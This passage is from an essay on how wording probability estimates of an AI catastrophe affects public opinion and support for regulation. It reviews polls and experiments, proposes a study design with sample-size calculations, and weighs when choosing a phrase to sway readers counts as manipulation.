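In May 2024, political researchers gave about 1,700 Americans a mock news article of roughly 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI. Another 1,330 people read only a short definition of AI. The table shows how far each article moved the average answer on seven-point scales, compared with the definition alone.

| Question | Benefits article | Risks article |
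|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, education and so on? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do you support developing AI further? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Is federal regulation important? | no significant change | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | no significant change | +0.31 |

(The researchers give the same two figures, +0.24 and −0.67, for a question about whether the benefits outweigh the risks, so one pair may be a copying mistake.)

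The last question is close to what precaution means here. The risks article raised agreement with it, but by less than half as much as it lowered support for AI. Again, a text changed people's opinion of the technology more than their view of what to do about it. The article covered everyday risks such as lost jobs, surveillance and errors, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about catastrophes.

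Shorter messages have had smaller effects. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* tested single sentences. Support for developing AI was 58 percent with no sentence, 59 percent after one about social progress, and 55 percent after one warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". The warning used a positive phrase ("could") but gave no probability, and no participants read a version with a negative phrase.

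### Arguments with and without replies

In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again.

In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. The researchers then removed the counterarguments, and in the main poll of 500 people, 20 percent (100 people) raised their estimates and 15 percent (75 people) lowered them. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If everyone who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap at least that large between the two groups would arise by chance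 about 6 percent of the time.

Much of the change in participants' answers was probably noise. People who used a slider changed their answers more in both directions, perhaps because they could not reproduce their first answer exactly. One of the eleven arguments was a control that said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, and participants rated it the third most compelling.

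The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. According to a reader who commented on the results, it said that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction. The participants' median estimate before reading anything was 11 percent, and the commenter suggested that seeing 5 percent led some of them to lower their estimates towards that figure. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, an alarming phrase can reassure readers when the number beside it is lower than they expected.

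The polls also support the concern that question format influences answers in the surveys of AI researchers. Participants gave substantially lower probabilities when they chose from buttons, which included options for under 1 percent and for 1–5 percent.

### Polls on a six-month pause

In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing certain AI systems. Pollsters then asked Americans about the idea, introducing it in different ways.

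| Poll | What the introduction said | Support |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | More than 1,000 technology leaders want a pause because of "profound risks" | 69% |
| Second YouGov poll, mid-April | Nothing | 58% |
| | The case for a pause | 61% |
| | The case for and against | 60% |
| Elsey and Moss, April | Some technology leaders want a pause, others disagree | 51% |

The first figure comes from YouGov (2023), which surveyed 20,810 adults. In the second poll, the firm randomly assigned respondents to one of three introductions, and the results hardly differed. The introduction with the case for a pause seems to have been much the same as the one used on 3 April, yet support was eight points lower. The results therefore differed more between two polls with similar wording than between the three introductions within one poll.

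That makes the 51 percent difficult to interpret. Elsey and Moss think their more neutral wording may explain the lower support, but they also surveyed a different pool of respondents and estimated that 20 percent of the population took a neutral position. Unlike YouGov's own comparison, their comparison with YouGov was not a randomised experiment.

A later poll got similar results for agreement with a statement and support for it. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 adults about a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fifty-nine percent agreed with the statement and 58 percent supported it. The group warns that people who endorse such a general statement may not support specific policies. In an AI Policy Institute poll a month later, 70 percent agreed with the same statement, according to Kestin and Soares.

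None of these questions gave a probability of catastrophe. They can show how much support depends on who seems to favour a pause, but not how much it depends on whether a catastrophe is called "unlikely" or said to have "a small chance" of happening.

### Changing the words but not the content

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the AI experiment closest to a pure test of wording. It tested whether people see AI differently when a text describes it in human terms. The researchers took published articles about language models or recommendation systems and wrote two versions of each, keeping the content otherwise the same. One version explained that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

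After excluding people who failed a reading test, the researchers had 815 American participants. Of these, 718 read one of the edited texts, and the other 97 read a "Doomsday" packet of unedited warnings about catastrophic risks. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about topics such as loss of control, safety testing and the overall effect of AI on society.

The researchers used Bayes factors to compare how well the data fit an effect versus no effect. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the results favoured no difference between human and mechanical language on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. The Doomsday packet, however, made readers see AI's effect on society less positively, with a Bayes factor above 147,000 in favour of a change, and reduced their faith in safety testing.

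The Doomsday result is weaker than that number suggests, because the researchers compared readers' answers only with the ones they had given earlier. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after people read the packet. Although the packet was about catastrophic risks, it had no clear effect on whether people thought humans might lose control of AI.

Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its language. This shouldn't be applied directly to probability phrases, because calling a machine's behaviour "thinking" doesn't tell readers whether to worry about it, whereas "unlikely" often seems to imply advice. The absence of an effect also doesn't extend to every kind of language about AI. In a German experiment with 862 people, machine-like wording in a news article increased trust in AI. Neither experiment asked readers how likely they thought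 a stated risk was.

### Why these studies cannot settle the question

To isolate the effect of direction, an experiment has to change only the probability phrase and check that readers still infer about the same probability. None of the studies above does both, and no published experiment on AI risk appears to.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Fear and hope articles | Emotional tone | The articles also contained different information |
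| Trippenbach and colleagues | Theme | Each theme was a different danger |
| Articles on benefits or risks | Which effects of AI readers learned about | The facts differed, not just the wording |
| AI Impacts | Argument, counterarguments, answer format | Readers' probability was the result, so nobody held it fixed |
| Polls on a pause | Background to the question | The questions gave no probability |
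| Hou and colleagues | Human or mechanical language | The probability phrases were not the target |

The fear article raised readers' estimates of the risk, so a rise in support after reading it may be a sensible response to new information.

Two other projects leave the same gap. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes research with 8,255 Americans on ways to talk about AI, such as metaphors and appeals to values. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) tested experts instead of the public, but varied the whole passage they read. For example, one group read a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and another read a news article that avoided the topic of existential risk.

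Directional phrases have appeared in this research only incidentally. Kestin and Soares's Harvard survey labelled the answer "5–20%" as "unlikely" and "20–40%" as "possible but unlikely". All respondents saw the same labels, so the survey cannot show whether calling the first range "a small chance" would have changed how many people picked it.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would give people one forecast worded in four ways. It would attribute all four versions to the same group of experts, because readers may treat a phrase as a hint only if they think somebody chose it. In the sentences below, "a catastrophe" means an event that participants have already read about, such as AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100.

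| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Negative phrase | It is unlikely that AI will cause a catastrophe. |
| Positive phrase | There is a small chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. |
| Percentage | There is a 15 percent probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. |
| Both directions with a percentage | AI will probably not cause a catastrophe, but there is a 15 percent probability that it will. |

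The 15 percent is a placeholder, close to what readers in the first flood experiment took "a small possibility" to mean. The researchers would first have to ask a separate group what probability each of the two phrases conveys in a sentence about AI, and then set the percentage to match. If the group gave clearly different probabilities for the two phrases, the researchers would have to replace one.

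The main outcome should be support for a specific policy with a stated drawback, such as a law requiring independent safety tests before the release of the most powerful models, even if this delays them by six months. Everyone would read the same description of the law. A second question would measure support for an FDA-style agency or a pause, since the fear and hope articles affected support for the two differently.

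After the policy questions, participants would say what probability they thought the experts had in mind. Asking this earlier might make everyone think in numbers and weaken the effect of the phrases. Participants would also give the lowest and highest probabilities the sentence could mean. Bodenberger and Thommes could not separate the effects of direction and ambiguity in their lottery experiment. These answers would show whether a difference in support came from a phrase's vagueness rather than its direction.

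Researchers could also ask participants how concerned they felt, whether they thought the experts were recommending action, and how many other experts they thought would agree. It would help to record each person's own estimate some days beforehand, because "unlikely" would contradict some people's expectations and confirm those of others, and the climate experiments suggest that this affects how people respond. Rethink Priorities found that the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 15 percent, while the most common answer was about 1 percent.

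If readers inferred the same probability from both phrases but supported the law more after the positive one, the phrases' direction would be the best explanation. If the wording changed only what readers thought was being recommended, they would have noticed the hint without changing their support for the law.

### How many people it would need

Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect if it exists, using a test that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time when it doesn't. To compare support in two groups, p₁ and p₂, they need approximately:

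people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. For a rise in support from 50 to 60 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or 384 people. A more exact version gives 388, so about 390 is a reasonable target. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the required sample because the difference is squared.

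| Rise in support | People per group | Four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | about 390 | about 1,560 |
| 50% to 55% | about 1,570 | about 6,280 |
| 50% to 54% | about 2,450 | about 9,800 |

These figures are for a study with one main comparison chosen in advance, such as the negative phrase against the positive one. Comparing all six pairs of versions, with a stricter test for each to avoid extra false alarms, would take about 600 people per group to detect the ten-point rise and about 2,400 to detect the five-point one.

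The effect of wording is probably smaller than ten points. Support for AI differed by only four points between people who read the sentence about the end of humanity and people who read the one about social progress, though those sentences differ far more than "unlikely" and "a small chance" do. With about 300 people per group, as in the fear and hope experiment, researchers would detect a rise from 50 to 55 percent less than a quarter of the time. With 1,570 per group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.5 points either way, so finding no difference would make a large effect of wording implausible.

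## Rewording one estimate honestly

In this invented example, a panel of experts estimates a 3 percent probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, where a catastrophe is an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The experts must report the estimate to ministers and the public, and they could word it in at least six ways.

| Wording | Probability readers would probably infer | Outcome they would probably think about |
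|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely that AI will cause a catastrophe. | Perhaps 19–24% | No catastrophe |
| There is a small probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. | Perhaps 15% | A catastrophe |
| There is a 3 percent probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. | 3% | A catastrophe |
| There is a 97 percent probability that AI will not cause a catastrophe. | 3%, if they subtract | No catastrophe |
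| We cannot rule out that AI will cause a catastrophe. | Anything above zero | A catastrophe |
| A short paragraph with both directions and the evidence | About 3%, with some doubt about the figure | Both |

The paragraph in the last row might read: "We estimate that there is about a 3 percent chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, and about a 97 percent chance that it does not. This is a judgement, because there is no record of similar events to calculate it from. Half of our 40 experts gave answers between 1 and 8 percent."

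Nobody has tested these sentences on readers. The predictions in the table come from experiments on other topics, mainly floods and climate.

"Unlikely" and "a small probability" both exaggerate the risk. Readers of the flood forecasts took such phrases to mean roughly 15 to 24 percent, five to eight times the panel's figure. Someone who believes the risk is 15 percent has five times as much reason to pay for prevention as someone who believes it is 3 percent. Climate researchers criticise "unlikely" for playing down hazards, but of the two phrases it may leave readers with the higher figure. It turns their attention away from the catastrophe and also gives them a probability that is far too high, so it is unclear whether they would end up more or less cautious than readers of "3 percent".

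The flood figures may not apply exactly to AI catastrophe. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, a 2022 review by Dhami and Mandel, reports that people read the same phrase as different percentages in different contexts. An AI catastrophe may seem so far-fetched that people take "unlikely" to mean a lower probability than they would for a flood. A stronger phrase, such as "very unlikely", would probably lower the figure too, but the review reports that people take even phrases meant for probabilities below 10 percent to mean much higher ones.

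The wording "3 percent" avoids this problem, but it probably still directs attention to the catastrophe, as "10–33%" did in the climate experiments. The main danger is that readers may mistake a judgement for a measurement. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, call it a popular misconception that a numerical probability must be a scientific estimate.

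"97 percent" contains the same information, but readers have to subtract to find the risk and then think about what the remaining 3 percent consists of, and many will do neither.

The phrase "we cannot rule out" gives no probability. A company with only test results can fairly use it, but this panel has an estimate, so the phrase would hide the most useful thing the panel knows.

### The argument that no wording is neutral

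Even the full paragraph mentions one outcome before the other. That suggests an argument that would excuse almost any choice of phrase:

1. Anyone who reports an estimate has to put it into some words or figures.
2. Those words or figures name the event, its absence, or both, and if they name both, one comes first.
3. What they name, and in which order, affects what readers think about and sometimes what they choose.
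4. So no wording is neutral.
5. If no wording is neutral, steering readers is no objection to a wording.
6. So the writer may pick whichever wording steers readers towards the right decision.

A writer has to choose some wording and put one outcome first. If the panel published nothing, people would fall back on whatever they already believed.

The claim about effects on readers is true only to a degree. In Marianne's case, the percentage produced a result between those of the two phrases. In the climate experiment with four sentences, the wording made no measurable difference to how concerned people felt. So some wordings influence readers much more than others, and on some outcomes none of them may have any influence. Even if no wording is perfectly neutral, people still have reason to prefer one that influences readers less.

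The argument fails because "steering is no objection" does not follow from "no wording is neutral". A similar argument appears in the debate about *nudges*, which are subtle, non-coercive changes to how a choice is presented, meant to get people to choose better. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea, replied to critics that the setting of a decision always influences people. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, report that Thaler and Sunstein therefore considered opposition to nudges "a literal non-starter".

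The philosopher Robert Noggle answers this with a story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which he revised in March 2026. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers cannot help bumping into each other. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, to make him late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse Jones's deliberate bump.

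A defender could fairly reply that Jones could have stood still, whereas a panel that has read the experiments knows how each phrase affects support and still has to pick one. But knowing that a phrase has an effect is different from choosing it for that effect. The difference would show if a new study found the opposite effect. A panel that wrote "3 percent" because it is the most accurate wording would keep it, while one that wrote "a small probability" to raise support for a law would switch to "unlikely".

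The panel still can't defend a phrase by saying that it merely stated the facts, because several phrases fit the same facts. It needs a reason for its choice, and some reasons are better than others.

### Is it manipulation?

Suppose the panel favours a law requiring safety tests. It learns from a trial that "a small probability" wins more support for the law than "unlikely" or "3 percent", and chooses that phrase for this reason. Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, and whether the panel's choice counts as manipulation depends on the definition.

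| Who proposed it | Manipulation is … | Does the panel's choice count? |
|---|---|---|
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | hidden influence that people could not easily notice | Probably, since few readers will think about the phrases they were not shown |
| Noggle | influence that works by inducing a mistake, such as a false belief or misplaced attention | Yes, if readers come to believe 15 percent; perhaps not, if they had been ignoring a real danger |
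| Klenk | influence by a method chosen without regard to whether it reveals reasons to people | Yes, if the panel cared only about support |
| Sunstein | influence that does not sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate | It depends on what else the panel tells them |

The first three come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the last comes from Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015). Sunstein agrees that nobody can describe a risk without framing it, but adds that "framing is not the same as manipulation".

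Two of Sunstein's examples are relevant to the panel's choice. In one, officials warn people that their chance of dying from heart disease will triple unless they change their behaviour. This is true, but the chance rises only from 1 to 3 in 100,000, and Sunstein considers the warning mildly manipulative. In the other, officials tell people how much money they lose by not saving energy, because losses move people more than gains do. He thinks this is probably not manipulation, since people can still work out the overall effect.

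The difference seems to be whether readers can work out the size of what they are deciding about. "A small probability" on its own resembles the heart disease warning, because readers can't tell from it that the estimate is 3 percent. "A small probability, about 3 percent" is closer to the energy example. It still draws attention to the catastrophe, but readers can decide that 3 percent is too little to worry about.

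A harder problem with Noggle's definition is who decides that a reader has made a mistake. Some philosophers use the influencer's own standard, under which a sincere campaigner who believes that people neglect AI risk would never be manipulating them by drawing attention to it. Others use an objective standard, but applying it requires knowing how much attention a 3 percent risk of catastrophe deserves, which is what the campaigner and the sceptic disagree about. The belief that the risk is 15 percent is easier to judge, because it is false whatever one thinks of the law.

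Calling something manipulation does not settle whether it is wrong. Most philosophers think manipulation is sometimes acceptable, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Shlomo Cohen goes further and argues that it isn't even typically bad, since people use mild forms of it all the time to smooth over awkwardness. An advocate for the law could add that a 3 percent chance of losing a tenth of humanity is an expected loss of about 24 million lives, which seems to outweigh the harm of a slightly loaded phrase.

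There are three good replies to this. First, the interrogator has no honest way to get the answer in time, but the panel can publish its figure and argue openly that 3 percent is too much. Second, a company that opposes the law could use the same reasoning to justify writing "97 percent" if it sincerely believed that delay would cost lives. Third, the panel may be wrong about the law even if it is right about the risk. Sunstein's main practical objection to manipulators is that they rarely know enough about other people's situations and values to choose for them.

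Much depends on who is writing. Sunstein points out that everyone knows advertisements and election campaigns are meant to persuade, while people expect something different from their government. Readers likewise expect a campaign group to write "there is a small probability of catastrophe", but they consult an expert panel because they think it is not campaigning. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and his colleagues published rules for such expert writers in *Nature* in 2020. *Be clear, be trustworthy* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2023) lists them: inform rather than persuade, offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and inoculate against misinformation. A panel that chose its wording to win support would break the first rule.

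### Should writers prefer positive phrases?

Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrases for low probabilities whenever possible. They argue that improbable events are often the ones people most need to prepare for, and that calling them "unlikely" may stop people from preparing. A positive phrase also names the event directly, as a percentage usually does.

Their advice has a good defence against the charge that it steers readers. The sentences they tested were IPCC findings, which are supposed to report what climate scientists agree on. Readers probably underestimated that agreement when they read "unlikely" and came closer to the truth when they read "a small probability". Under Noggle's definition, correcting such a mistake is the opposite of manipulation.

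This defence is much weaker for AI, because experts do disagree about the probability of a catastrophe. If a positive phrase made readers think most experts accept the panel's estimate, it would give them a false belief instead of correcting one.

The advice also has a drawback. Dhami and Mandel count the extra false alarms in the evacuation game as evidence that positive phrases can bias decisions. People disagree about how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid an AI catastrophe, and writers should not settle that question for them through an unnoticed choice of phrase.

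Juanchich and colleagues concede that negative phrases are not misleading in themselves. Such phrases suit unsupported claims that readers can put aside, such as the claim that current climate change is natural. This is sensible, but it makes their rule hard to apply to AI. Under it, someone who thinks the danger is real but improbable should write "a small probability", and someone who thinks the idea has no support should write "unlikely". A writer therefore has to decide whether the catastrophe deserves attention before choosing the phrase, and readers then take the phrase as a sign of whether it does.

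Authors already choose words for reasons other than probability. According to Dhami and Mandel, IPCC authors admit choosing terms to suit policymakers, who want information they can act on. A rule favoring positive phrases would replace one bias with another. The practices below would instead make the choice of phrase matter less.

### Put the number first

The best evidence on mixing words and numbers comes from Mandel and Irwin, who analysed the answers of 1,202 Canadians and Americans. Participants read about a crisis that threatened 1,000 displaced civilians. They saw NATO's probability lexicon, in which "unlikely" means 10–40 percent and "likely" means 60–90 percent, though some saw it without the percentages. They then read an analyst's forecast that half of the civilians would survive, or that half would die, and estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

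| How the analyst wrote the forecast | Best estimate fell in NATO's range | Answered exactly 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 40% | 23% |
| Words and the range | 69% | 6% |
| The range only | 69% | 3% |

The first column of results covers people who had read the full lexicon moments earlier. When given only words, they still typically estimated close to 50 percent for both "unlikely" and "likely". Some of them probably chose 50 to mean "I don't know".

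This comparison favours numbers, since anyone who read "a 10% – 40% chance" could copy a figure from the sentence. Nearly a third of them still missed the range. The experiment measured whether people understood the estimate, not whether they made better decisions. Dhami and Mandel cite a more relevant study, in which numbers made national security officials more willing to gather further information and did not lead to riskier or overconfident decisions.

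The word added nothing to the number, and it may do harm, especially when it comes first. In research that Dhami and Mandel review, forecasters who wrote "unlikely" before "20%" lost more credibility after a mistake than those who wrote the number first. Patients also gave higher estimates of side effects when they read a frequency with a word such as "common" than when they read it alone.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) requires its staff to always give the range of probabilities. If they also use a word, the number must come first, as in "66–90% certain (likely)".

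Mandel and Irwin found that people with weaker number skills also did worse at matching NATO's probability terms to its numerical ranges. Using words instead of numbers therefore doesn't remove the difficulty, though many writers avoid numbers because they think the public cannot handle them.

Readers may mistake a range in brackets for the analyst's own uncertainty about the event, when the lexicon's "10–40%" only defines the word "unlikely". For the panel's 3 percent estimate, "unlikely (0–33%)" would be correct under the IPCC's lexicon but would hide the number. It is better to give the estimate and then explain what the range around it means. In one of EFSA's examples, experts estimate that 16 in 100 slaughtered dairy cows in Europe were pregnant, and they are 50 percent certain that the true figure is between 9 and 27.

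Ranges have drawbacks, including some that matter for precaution. Some people treat the top of a range as the correct value, and in one experiment that Dhami and Mandel describe, nearly half of participants waited for better information before deciding, even though waiting was costly. But the common fear that admitting uncertainty destroys trust seems exaggerated. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website. Numerical uncertainty made people less confident in the figure, as it should, but they still trusted the source.

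### State both directions

A panel that estimates a 3 percent chance of the catastrophe should also state the 97 percent chance that it will not happen. The evidence for this practice is weaker than the evidence for using numbers, because the experiments described here compared single sentences and did not test a sentence that gives both chances. The main reason to give both is that readers may never think about the catastrophe if they see only "97 percent" and may think about nothing else if they see only "3 percent."

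An estimate that states both the chance of catastrophe and the chance of avoiding it needs a figure for each, because "unlikely to happen, and likely not to" stresses twice that a catastrophe is improbable. "AI may or may not cause a catastrophe" creates the false balance that Spiegelhalter's rules warn against, because it presents a 3 percent outcome and a 97 percent outcome as equals.

One outcome still has to come first, so the panel could decide to begin every finding with the event it was asked about, whether or not that event is welcome. The order would then not depend on what the panel hopes readers will do.

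### Settle the words before the result

A panel that chooses a word after seeing its estimate can pick the one that suits its purpose. Adopting a table of probability terms beforehand prevents this. EFSA's staff may use the terms in its table only for the probabilities listed there, which also keeps "likely" from meaning 50 percent in one press release and 80 percent in another.

Readers may still take the word as a hint about what the panel thinks, so the panel has to tell them that the word came from the table.

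Publishing the table is not enough. About half of the participants who saw NATO's full lexicon opened it again before answering. Those who did gave better answers when forecasts were in words, but still did worse than people who were given the numbers. Researchers have also tried basing the ranges on what people take the words to mean. According to Dhami and Mandel, this helps, but agreement remains far from complete.

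The people who design the table also influence readers, and a table that uses "unlikely" for every low probability influences them in every report. The advantage is that this influence is the same whatever the result, and critics can debate the table openly before anyone knows which side it will help. For catastrophic risks, the table would need several steps below 1 percent, which the IPCC's lacks.

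### Use the same words for benefits and harms

The panel might also estimate a 3 percent probability that AI will end poverty by 2100. If it writes that there is "a small chance" of ending poverty and that a catastrophe is "unlikely", it uses a positive phrase for the benefit and a negative one for the harm, though the probabilities are the same. Judging by Marianne's migraine and the evacuation game, both choices would push readers towards going ahead with AI, and swapping the phrases would push them towards caution.

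Writers can check whether a phrase expresses a hope or a fear along with the probability by replacing the event in their sentence with an equally probable one that they feel the opposite way about. If the new sentence sounds wrong, the phrase was expressing more than the probability.

Such feelings do affect how people word probabilities. In a study that Dhami and Mandel describe, participants had to tell a friend that the friend's shares had a 50 percent chance of losing value. Those who wanted to spare the friend's feelings were more likely to call this "a small probability", while those who only wanted to inform were more likely to say "evenly probable". An organisation that reports on its own products has at least as much reason to soften bad news.

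The check also applies to risk labels, not only to probability phrases. A company that calls its risks "low" and its benefits "substantial" should be able to say what size of benefit it would call "low".

### Be willing to say why

The last practice is to write down the reason for choosing a phrase and check whether it could be published next to the estimate. A panel could publish "We wrote 'a small probability' because some readers take 'unlikely' to mean that we have dismissed the danger" without embarrassment. Publishing "We wrote 'a small probability' because it raised support for the law by four points" would damage the panel, although a campaign group might withstand it. "We wrote it because people will blame us less if the catastrophe happens" would also damage the panel. That reason is a real temptation, because forecasters who use a positive phrase keep more credibility when an improbable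 event occurs.

This follows from Sunstein's remark that a justified feeling of betrayal afterwards is often the mark of manipulation. He considers openness necessary in ordinary cases but not sufficient. A cinema that announced subliminal advertisements before the film would still be wrong to show them, because the warning would not help the audience resist them. A disclosed phrase is different if the number appears beside it, because readers can then ignore the phrase and use the number.

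There is little experimental evidence on whether such disclosure changes how people react to a probability, so the case for it is ethical. EFSA acknowledges a similar gap in its guidance, parts of which rest on judgement and reasoning because the research does not cover every question.

### When there is room for only one sentence

Newspapers will not print the panel's paragraph, and most ministers will see only one line of a summary. A reasonable line would be "Experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 3 percent."

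The wording "about 3 percent" is not neutral, because it probably makes people think more of the catastrophe than of its absence. But readers can work out from it that the chance of no catastrophe is about 97 percent, compare it with other risks or multiply it by a loss, and "about" shows that the figure is not exact. It also leaves out how much the experts disagreed, so a writer with space for a few more words should add "with most answers between 1 and 10 percent", if that is true. A phrase such as "unlikely" or "a small probability" would take up the same space and give readers less information.
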